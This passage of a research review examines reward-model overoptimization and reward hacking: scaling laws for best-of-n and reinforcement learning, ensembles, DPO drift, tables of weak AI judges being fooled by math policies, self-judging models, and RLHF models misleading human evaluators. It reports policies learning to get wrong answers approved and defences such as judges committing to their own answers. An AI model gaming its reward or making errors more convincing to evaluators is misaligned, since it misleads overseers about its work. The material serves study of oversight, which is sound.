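Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. In best-of-n sampling, true quality peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and the whole gain is gone by d = 5. With a better reward model whose β is 0.1, the peak doubles to 2.5 and occurs at d = 5, the same distance at which the worse model's gain is gone.

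The safe KL distance, which is d², rises fourfold, from 6.25 to 25 nats. Best-of-n sampling has a KL distance of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it would take about 1,400 samples per question to reach the peak at 6.25 nats and about 200 billion to reach the one at 25 nats. A developer with the better reward model would run out of computing power long before overoptimizing with best-of-n sampling.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, and its peak is more sensitive to β. In an illustrative case with α at 1 and β at 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a true score of 1.8. If β falls by a quarter, to 0.3, the peak moves to d = 10.3, or 106 nats, and the score rises to 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore raise the peak score substantially, but a modest error in estimating β would put the stopping point far from the peak.

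Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own scores. This is a problem for developers, because without a gold standard those are the only scores they see.

Gao and colleagues also suggested what the two coefficients mean. Suppose that the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. Among answers selected for a high score, the expected share of the gain that is real is

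Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)],

or half if the two variances are equal. Noise of this kind wastes part of the effort but never makes quality fall, so they connect it with α. The fall, and hence most of β, probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

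### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, both coefficients for best-of-n sampling changed smoothly with the reward model's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. Under the fitted formula, small and large reward models improve the policy about equally at first, but the improvement lasts longer with larger ones. A developer who compared reward models of two sizes in a short training run might therefore see no difference between them.

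The logarithmic trend held over a thousandfold range of sizes, which is encouraging, but it can't continue forever. If β kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it would eventually reach zero, and the formula would predict that no amount of optimization does any harm.

Training on more comparisons also led to higher true scores and less overoptimization, though the trends in α and β were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. More training on the same comparisons is therefore a poor substitute for new judgments from the supervisor. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger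 reward models didn't need much less data to do better than guessing. They noted that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their set-up.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose that developers divide the training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

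k × (d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

Each doubling of the number of stages then adds the same amount, 0.69βd. Fresh labels help because the policy has less time to exploit any one reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and expected it to fail if the stages were very short.

A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL distance but did not improve the true score at any given distance, so stopping early would have worked as well. This result might depend heavily on the training settings.

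Larger reward models and more data also gave better final policies in work outside OpenAI. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random in most experiments, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

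They also trained five copies of each reward model, differing only in their random starting points and the order of the data, and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. An answer then earns a high reward only if all five copies score it highly. In best-of-n sampling, this eliminated overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality. Using five copies helped in addition to using larger reward models, and training extra copies takes far less compute than pretraining a larger model. But the copies learned from the same labels, so taking the lowest score can't correct an error that all five learned from the supervisor.

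### A policy five times larger

The result most relevant to Steinhardt's question also has some of the least evidence behind it. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter reward model for both. They expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also almost the same. The larger policy started better and gained less from training. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

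If this held in general, hacking would hardly rise as the policy became more capable, which would be a very favorable answer to Steinhardt. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which they acknowledged were too few to establish a trend. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. Later evidence on policy size is mixed.

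### Methods without a separate reward model

By 2024 many developers had stopped training a separate reward model. In *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, they adjust the policy π itself to make it more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other, relative to a fixed reference policy π_ref. The policy then acts as its own reward model, with an implied reward for an answer y proportional to ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Removing the separate reward model does not necessarily prevent overoptimization.

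*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It used DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its reference. The gold standard for quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. Quality first rose and then fell as the KL distance from the reference grew. Under loose constraints, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

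A small example shows how this can happen without a reward model to exploit. Suppose the data contain two contradictory judgments, one preferring answer A to B and one preferring B to A, and the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. A policy that gives A and B a 50% chance each fits these judgments as well as possible, but so does one that gives them 5% each and puts the remaining 90% on an answer C that nobody has judged. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can let the policy drift toward answers outside the data.

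Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the new curves well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But their formula for best-of-n sampling, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL distance), fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they aren't enough to determine which formula is right.

The model with 1 billion parameters moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost at once. The model with 6.9 billion held up better, and with one of the three methods it barely deteriorated. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as the length of a summary. In these methods the policy and the reward model are the same network, so a larger network is both a more capable policy and a better reward model, and the two effects can't be separated here.

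### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues had left open how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed an answer in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that developers allow, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average, so no method of learning from the comparisons can gain more than that. A policy that stays within a KL distance of K also can't gain more than σ√(2K), so the lower of the two limits applies.

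Adding data therefore helps very little. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The law also implies that the permitted KL distance should grow with ln M, so each doubling of the data allows only about 0.7 nats more.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and they used no human labels. The limits apply to the best achievable gain and don't predict β, which measures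 how steeply quality falls when developers optimize too far.

### Why a larger or more accurate reward model may not be more robust

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If this is true, developers could choose a reward model by testing it on a fixed set of answers. However, more recent results suggest that reward models with the same test loss can differ in robustness.

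In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories. But when both kinds were used to train policies, the immediate judges led to the better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, training with a version that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

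A larger judge helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For judges that answered immediately, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 136 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 69% of direct comparisons. Under the reasoning judges, the larger policy peaked sooner, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

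These results depend on the gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, and preferred the story from the immediate judges' policy in only 42. The policies may have been exploiting the gold model as well, which would make the ranking of the two kinds of judge doubtful.

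Average accuracy and AUC barely reflect rare errors, which matter more as optimization pressure rises. If a reward model ranks answers correctly except for the 1% it scores highest, which are all bad, then choosing the highest-scoring of four samples yields one of these bad answers about 4% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it almost always does. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives the same pattern theoretically, with errors among high-reward answers that may do little harm at small KL distances but make quality collapse at larger ones.

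A larger reward model also doesn't necessarily withstand known tricks better. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a good answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a reward model. For the legal and compliance questions, lawyers prepared the good answers, and a language model rewrote each with one defect, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Eight openly available reward models scored as follows on the 967 test pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

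| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer scored higher, all pairs | Same, on its worst of 13 kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 68% | 34% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70% | 46% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74% | 21% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 83% | 66% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71% | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84% | 61% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 billion | 72% | 40% |
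| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 80% | 61% |

The largest model did worse than one of the models with 3 billion parameters. Within the InternLM2 family, the model with 20 billion parameters averaged 10 points higher than the one with 1.8 billion, but it did worse on two of the three kinds of false authority. The 10-point gain is also smaller than the 12-point difference between two models that both have 8 billion parameters.

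This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who varied size while keeping the data and training method the same. The eight models differ in all three, and the differences in data and method seem to matter at least as much as size. The benchmark also uses fixed pairs of answers rather than a policy optimized against each reward model, so it can't show where overoptimization would begin.

Liu and colleagues also made the reward models more robust without enlarging them. Each model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers and multiplies it by a list of weights to compute a score. For the kinds of flaw each model detected worst, Liu and colleagues took the pairs it had ranked wrongly and calculated the average difference between the representations of the flawed and the good answers. They then altered the weights so that differences in those directions counted less, or even against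 the answer. This required only a small set of examples and no further training, and it raised the share of correct rankings on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 percentage points. They didn't train policies against the edited models, so it is unknown whether a policy would find other flaws to exploit.

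## Whether weaker AI judges are fooled sooner and more deeply

Reward models learn to score from preferences, but the judges in most of the experiments below are existing language models that were not trained for the task, and their weights stay fixed while the policy learns. These experiments can help decide whether hacking depends on the difference in skill between judge and policy (the gap account) or on the judge's own accuracy (the judge account).

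The two accounts make the same prediction for most comparisons. Suppose two judges have skills of 60 and 80 on a common scale, and two policies have skills of 40 and 60. For either policy, replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one raises both the judge's skill and its lead over the policy, so both accounts predict less hacking. The accounts disagree when the weaker judge grades the weaker policy and the stronger judge grades the stronger policy. The judge's lead is 20 in both pairings, so the gap account predicts equal hacking, but the judge account predicts less under the stronger judge. A crossed design includes pairings like these.

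There were reasons to expect the capability gap between policy and judge to matter. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that policies hacked a judge faster after it had been weakened, and one theoretical model of oversight makes success depend on the difference between two Elo ratings. *LM as RM*, which used reasoning language models as judges, reports that policies with 1.7 billion parameters trained successfully only with a judge larger than themselves. But larger judges are usually more accurate, so neither experiment rules out the possibility that the judge's own accuracy, rather than the gap, explains the result.

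### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Wang varied both the policy and the judge in an experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training on 2,000 worked solutions, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang used eight judges, pairing four with both policies and four with only one, for a total of 12 pairings with two to four runs each.

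To put the skills of judge and policy on one scale, Wang converted the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy a to log-odds:

capability gap = ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − ln[a / (1 − a)].

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. Before training, Wang measured AUC separately on each policy's answers, so the same judge has a different AUC for each policy. In the table, onset is the typical step at which the fooled fraction passed 0.3.

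| Judge (parameters) | Policy | AUC | Capability gap | Onset | Plateau | False positive rate, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14 | 0.98 | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.97 | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.82 | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 1.0 | 23 | 0.65 | 36% → 78% |
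| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49 | 0.37 | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 1.5 | 45 | 0.41 | 22% → 54% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.762 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.83 | 45% → 91% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34 | 0.80 | 54% → 91% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23 | 0.67 | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.759 | 1.9 | 13 | 0.99 | 43% → 99% |
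| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 0.5 billion | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17 | 0.85 | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 1.5 billion | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.98 | 55% → 99% |

More accurate judges had lower plateaus. The Spearman rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. In every family with two or more sizes, larger judges had lower plateaus. The drop was steepest between the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, from 0.82 to 0.37 against the smaller policy. In the Llama and OLMo-2 families, the two sizes also came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

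A judge's size is a poor guide to its plateau across model families. Against the same policy, the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC doesn't fully explain the differences either, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge started with almost the same AUC and ended 0.14 apart. Even the best judge in the experiment was still accepting about half of the wrong answers by the end.

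### What a more capable policy changed

In Wang's formula, changing the policy shifts the gap by the same amount for every judge. The two accounts therefore differ only in their predictions for a fixed judge and a changing policy. Under the gap account, the larger policy should fool a given judge sooner and more deeply.

The larger policy mostly did not fool the judges sooner or more deeply. It reached the 0.3 threshold later under three of the four judges used with both policies, and only slightly earlier under the fourth, at step 45 instead of 49. Its plateau was lower under three judges and slightly higher under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but that last difference disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the gold standard had misread.

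One result points the other way. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger policy's onset under the 7-billion-parameter judge came at about step 90, compared with step 192 for the smaller policy. Wang's pre-registered decision rule used this threshold and indicated a policy effect under the strong judge only. Wang didn't accept that conclusion, because the plateau under this judge is so close to 0.5 that small fluctuations determine when a run crosses the threshold. The argument is reasonable, and the two policies look alike at a threshold of 0.3, but accepting it means departing from a pre-registered rule.

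Before training began, all four judges accepted more wrong answers from the more capable policy than from the less capable one. The strongest judge, for instance, accepted 22% instead of 16%. This fits the earlier explanation that stronger models make subtler mistakes. The fooled fraction subtracts these initial errors, so it measures only the increase during training. In these data, greater capability raised the initial error rate but did not make the later increase larger.

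The more capable policy added almost no hacking, or reduced it. This is welcome, but it leaves the ratio for the returns to better supervision without a useful value, because the formula divides by the added hacking. The largest change from tripling the policy's size was a 0.16 drop in the plateau, while roughly doubling the size of the Qwen judge lowered it by 0.44 against the smaller policy. If that pattern held for much stronger models, a small improvement in supervision would offset a large increase in capability. But results from two small policies can't establish whether it holds, or rule out a sudden change at some higher level of capability.

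### How far the evidence separates the two accounts

Wang also chose two comparisons in advance for which the accounts make opposite predictions. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded the smaller policy, with a gap of 2.4 in the judge's favor, and the 7-billion-parameter judge graded the larger policy, with a gap of 1.5. Under the gap account, hacking should start no earlier where the gap is larger, but it started 2.6 times sooner there and its plateau was 0.40 higher. The smaller policy had also moved less from its starting point when hacking began, 5 to 7 nats compared with 13 to 16 for the larger policy, so faster learning per step doesn't fully explain the difference. The second comparison, between gaps of 1.8 and 1.0, had the same outcome.

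These comparisons count against the gap account, but Wang specified them as descriptions, not formal tests. Over all 12 pairings, onset correlated at 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and chance could explain either correlation. The plateau's correlation with AUC was 0.38 stronger than its correlation with the gap, but the interval for that difference runs from zero to 0.95. The intervals are probably too narrow, since the pairings share judges and policies and aren't independent. The data favor the judge account but don't rule out the gap account.

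In 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the policy, but worries about oversight mostly concern judges that are smaller. Wang added the Qwen3 judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, to test that case. A still smaller Qwen2.5 model had failed the entry test because it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The Qwen3 judge was smaller than the policy but hardly less skilled, since it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems. The policy fooled it about as fast as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, and both plateaus were too close to 1 to show a difference. The Llama judge with almost the same AUC took nearly twice as long to fool. This pairing shows no sign that the gap between policy and judge matters, but it doesn't test what happens when a policy is far better than its judge.

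### Accuracy under the judges and under correct rewards

In Wang's runs, the judges came to approve more of the policies' answers, but little of that gain came from better mathematics. Average accuracy on the held-out problems rose by at most 4 percentage points in any pairing, and it fell under the weaker judges. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, approval of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% by step 150, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the smallest OLMo-2 judge, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

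The training recipe might have caused the flat accuracy, so Wang repeated the training with correct rewards. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' errors had held it back. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, and it might not have improved in 150 steps under any supervisor. However, its accuracy didn't collapse with correct rewards, so the judges were still responsible for its falls to 2% and 9%.

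Accuracy on the training problems looked much better. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, by 23 points for the larger policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. During training, the policy picks its words partly at random and makes slips that it avoids when it always picks the likeliest word. After 50 steps, Wang found that accuracy on held-out problems had also risen by 23 points when the policy picked words partly at random, but by only 3.5 points when it always picked the likeliest word, which is within the noise. Training had mainly made the policy more consistent in giving the answers it already favored. The same early rise appeared with correct rewards, so it isn't a symptom of hacking. But a researcher who looked only at training accuracy could easily conclude that the judge was teaching the policy mathematics.

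### What the accepted mistakes looked like

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers from the 11 pairings with the larger judges, all of which a judge had accepted and the gold standard had marked wrong. The first error was a bad plan, such as a missing step, in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The answer that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures to get 31 is typical of the slips, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave it 0.82 out of 1. The 3-billion-parameter judge accepted an answer that calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550.

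The policies don't seem to have tricked the judges. The accepted wrong answers were fluent and mostly a little shorter than the rejected ones, so they weren't padded, and Wang found no special phrases that made a judge accept an answer. Before training, the smaller policy had already produced two wrong solutions to the problem with the sum of 550, and the judge had accepted one of them. The judge already missed this kind of mistake, and training seems to have made it more common and more convincing. The mistakes weren't cruder under weaker judges. The first mistake was an arithmetic slip in 10, 12 and 9 of 40 answers under the Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

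### Predicting the plateau before training

A developer choosing between judges would like to know their plateaus without paying for the training runs. Wang compared eight new measures with three standard ones, including AUC, on the first eight pairings. The calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance that an answer is right rises with the judge's raw score, did best. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

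Picking the best of many candidates after seeing the outcomes tends to favor lucky ones. Wang therefore fixed the prediction formula, recorded a digital fingerprint of it and ran three new judges without looking at the results. AUC ranked their plateaus correctly. The calibration slope got one of the three comparisons wrong, and its average error was 0.19, twice that of AUC. But a random guess ranks three judges correctly one time in six, so the test can't establish that AUC is a good predictor. It does illustrate that a correlation of 0.95 on eight pairings is weak evidence.

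Measures of the judge alone may also miss how often the policy produces each trick. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* studied crude tricks, such as answering with a single curly bracket, and multiplied the judge's false positive rate for each trick by how often the starting policy produced it. In every run of the main experiment where a trick took over, the one with the highest product did so first. The false positive rate alone identified that trick in only half of those runs. Policies also exploited a judge fine-tuned for higher accuracy more often than they exploited the model it came from. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the policy beforehand, because it almost never produced them by itself. If natural mistakes behave the same way, how often the policy already makes each one matters as well as its skill, and neither the gap account nor the judge account includes that frequency.

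### A model that judges its own answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the policy and the judge are copies of one Qwen3 model. The model writes four answers to each question, judges them without seeing the correct answer, and learns through direct preference optimization to favor answers it accepted over those it rejected. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this self-play raised the share of answers to held-out questions that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still hardly changed.

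To check whether the model's answers fooled only the judge it was trained against, the study gave the same answers to other judges that had played no part in the training. The fooled fractions in the last column are calculated from the reported rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
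| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Panel of Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.20 |

The errors carried over to every judge, though to very different degrees. Even the panel accepted more than half of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if its three judges had erred independently. The study's explanation is that all such judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that becomes more plausible gets past all of them together. Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and raised the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. The ensembles that worked for Coste and colleagues may therefore offer less protection when all the members respond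 to the same feature of an answer.

Wang found weaker carry-over. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge barely fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes fooled it, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. A policy trained against a better judge may learn to write answers that are more convincing in general. If so, a second judge adds less protection as the first one improves.

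Chance also affects the results more than the averages suggest. When the study repeated self-play with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Comparisons between model sizes that rest on three runs each may therefore partly reflect chance.

### Whether the two studies conflict

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* repeated self-play with four sizes of Qwen3 on a fixed set of 128 problems. The pass rate ended 64 points above the true accuracy for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 61 points above for 4 billion, 62 for 8 billion and 53 for 14 billion. The fooled fraction did not decline with size across the three larger models, where it was about 0.69, 0.88 and 0.73. These results seem to contradict Wang's finding that larger judges are harder to fool.

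But in self-play the policy grows along with the judge, so the gap between them is zero at every size. The gap account then predicts a roughly constant amount of hacking, which is close to what happened. The judge account predicts a decline only if the larger models were better at judging their own answers, and their false positive rates before training did not improve steadily with size. The results are therefore consistent with both accounts.

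The judges in the table above allow a fairer test, since they all marked the same answers. Within the Qwen3 family, the fooled fraction falls from 0.73 to 0.60 to 0.46 as the judge grows, and judges of similar size from different families differ widely. Both patterns match Wang's. The model had trained only against the smallest of the three Qwen3 judges, which inflates the first figure but can't be the cause of the difference between the other two. A similar test on programming problems took 16 programs per problem from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and selected one that the judge approved of. Approval of the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 points when the same small model was the judge, and by 38 points when the judge had 8 billion parameters.

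The programming test also showed that a judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as the model. With strict instructions, a Llama judge's approval rate was 11 points below the share of programs that actually worked. With more lenient instructions, it was 72 points above. Comparisons of judges by size or family should therefore keep the instructions the same, and a developer might gain more from testing instructions than from buying a larger model.

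In self-play, the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy also has an arithmetic limit, which can look like an effect of capability. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap can be at most 100% minus the true accuracy. The study calculates this ceiling from the accuracy before training, because self-play barely changes accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ceiling was 79 points and the observed gap was 74. When the same model could reason at length, it solved 84% of a similar set of problems, so the ceiling was 16 points, and the gap was 9. A more capable policy has fewer wrong answers to pass off as right ones, which is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean the judge has become harder to fool. The judge's false positive rate still ended at 54%.

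The ceiling rises if the policy's accuracy falls during training. In Wang's runs with the smallest OLMo-2 judge, the policy's starting accuracy of 33% implied a ceiling of 67 points. Accuracy then fell to 2% while the judge accepted everything, which produced a gap of 98 points. Estimating that risk is low from a policy's initial accuracy therefore assumes that training won't reduce that accuracy.

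### Policies larger than their judges

Raychev and colleagues come closer to testing a policy that is more capable than its judge. They paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. They didn't test every combination of sizes, so their largest policy was paired only with a judge half its size.

Under a judge that answered immediately, the policy with 8 billion parameters, trained by a judge with 4 billion, wrote the best stories of all, although it should have done badly if the judge's lead over the policy mattered most. Its Elo rating averaged 1,645 over its five best checkpoints, compared with 1,513 for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by an 8-billion-parameter judge. Under judges that reasoned first, the order was reversed, with 1,402 for the larger policy and 1,488 for the smaller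 one. Together with the larger policy's earlier peak under these judges, this could mean that the gap between judge and policy matters for some kinds of judge and not for others, but each pairing was run only once.

In the fitted curves from the current version of the work, doubling the size of the policy added about 176 Elo points with immediate judges, more than the 136 from doubling the size of the judge. With reasoning judges, the two gains were nearly equal. These results don't support the finding Wang cites from a 2025 version, that the size of the judge mattered most.

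Elo ratings also measure quality rather than hacking. A larger policy writes better stories from the start, so its rating can stay high even if it exploits the judge heavily. Quality and hacking can be told apart only where the judge's ratings and the gold model's ratings move in opposite directions, as they did when a reasoning judge trained a policy of its own size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to the judge and fell from 803 to 502 according to the gold model. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Raychev and colleagues don't report a measure like the fooled fraction for each pairing, so their results can't be compared with Wang's.

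### A judge that commits to its own answer first

The judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* made errors on problems they could solve. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 93% of the problems on its own, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. Telling it to solve each problem before scoring didn't help much, and the false positive rate was still 72%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched, even though the policy's answer was still in view. A Llama judge given the same procedure accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. Hiding the policy's answer completely worked equally well, and the Qwen3 judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

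The remedy works because a wrong answer now passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. As long as the judge really does work independently,

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems,

which is 7% for a judge that solves 93%. The limit can also serve as a diagnostic. A judge that can solve 93% of the problems but accepts 72% of wrong answers can't be working independently, whatever its instructions. It must be letting the answer in front of it influence its own solution, as a teacher might who reads the pupil's working first and finds that it all seems to follow.

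The procedure also prevented the hacking when used as a reward. In three self-play runs with hidden answers, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

The procedure mainly requires a judge that can do the task. In the programming test, writing a solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's excess approval from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, excess approval rose from 59 to 64 points. The mathematics experiment was unusually favorable because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, in its restricted format, could solve only about 20%. A developer with such a capable judge could do almost as well by using the judge's answers as an answer key. The procedure also needs answers that can be checked for an exact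 match, which rules out essays and most advice.

For a judge that solves only 30% of the problems, the limit on the false positive rate rises to 70%, and the judge would also reject most right answers, because they differ from its own. Training could then reward the policy for reproducing the judge's mistakes. The judge account therefore offers only limited comfort, because a judge's accuracy depends on the problems, and developers give harder problems to more capable policies. Even if the gap has no effect of its own, a judge that was accurate enough to train the last policy may not be accurate enough on the problems meant to train the next one.

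## How the supervisor's time and effort change what gets past

A developer can have a weak supervisor check more carefully instead of replacing it. A person can spend more minutes on each answer, a program can run more tests, and a judge can reason for longer. Steinhardt proposed measuring supervision by time partly because developers can buy more of it. More checking almost certainly catches more mistakes in an ordinary sample of answers. Whether it reduces reward hacking is less clear, because the policy adapts to whatever checking it faces.

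### People with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Another of the same size wrote programs for algorithmic problems. Thirty-five people judged the arguments, with three minutes per question, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They judged output from before and after RLHF, and the human study took 150 hours.

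These evaluators were probably more careful than Steinhardt's hurried crowd workers. They could search the passage or run the program on their own inputs, and a correct verdict on a question earned them $3 instead of $1.50. Wen and colleagues also screened 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and kept only those who did well enough. But reading a whole passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes.

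After training, the evaluators approved more answers, although correctness barely improved. The last column gives the fooled fraction that the reported rates imply.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' overall error rate | False positive rate | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.41 |
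| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.44 |
| Programs, two simple tests per problem | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.26 |
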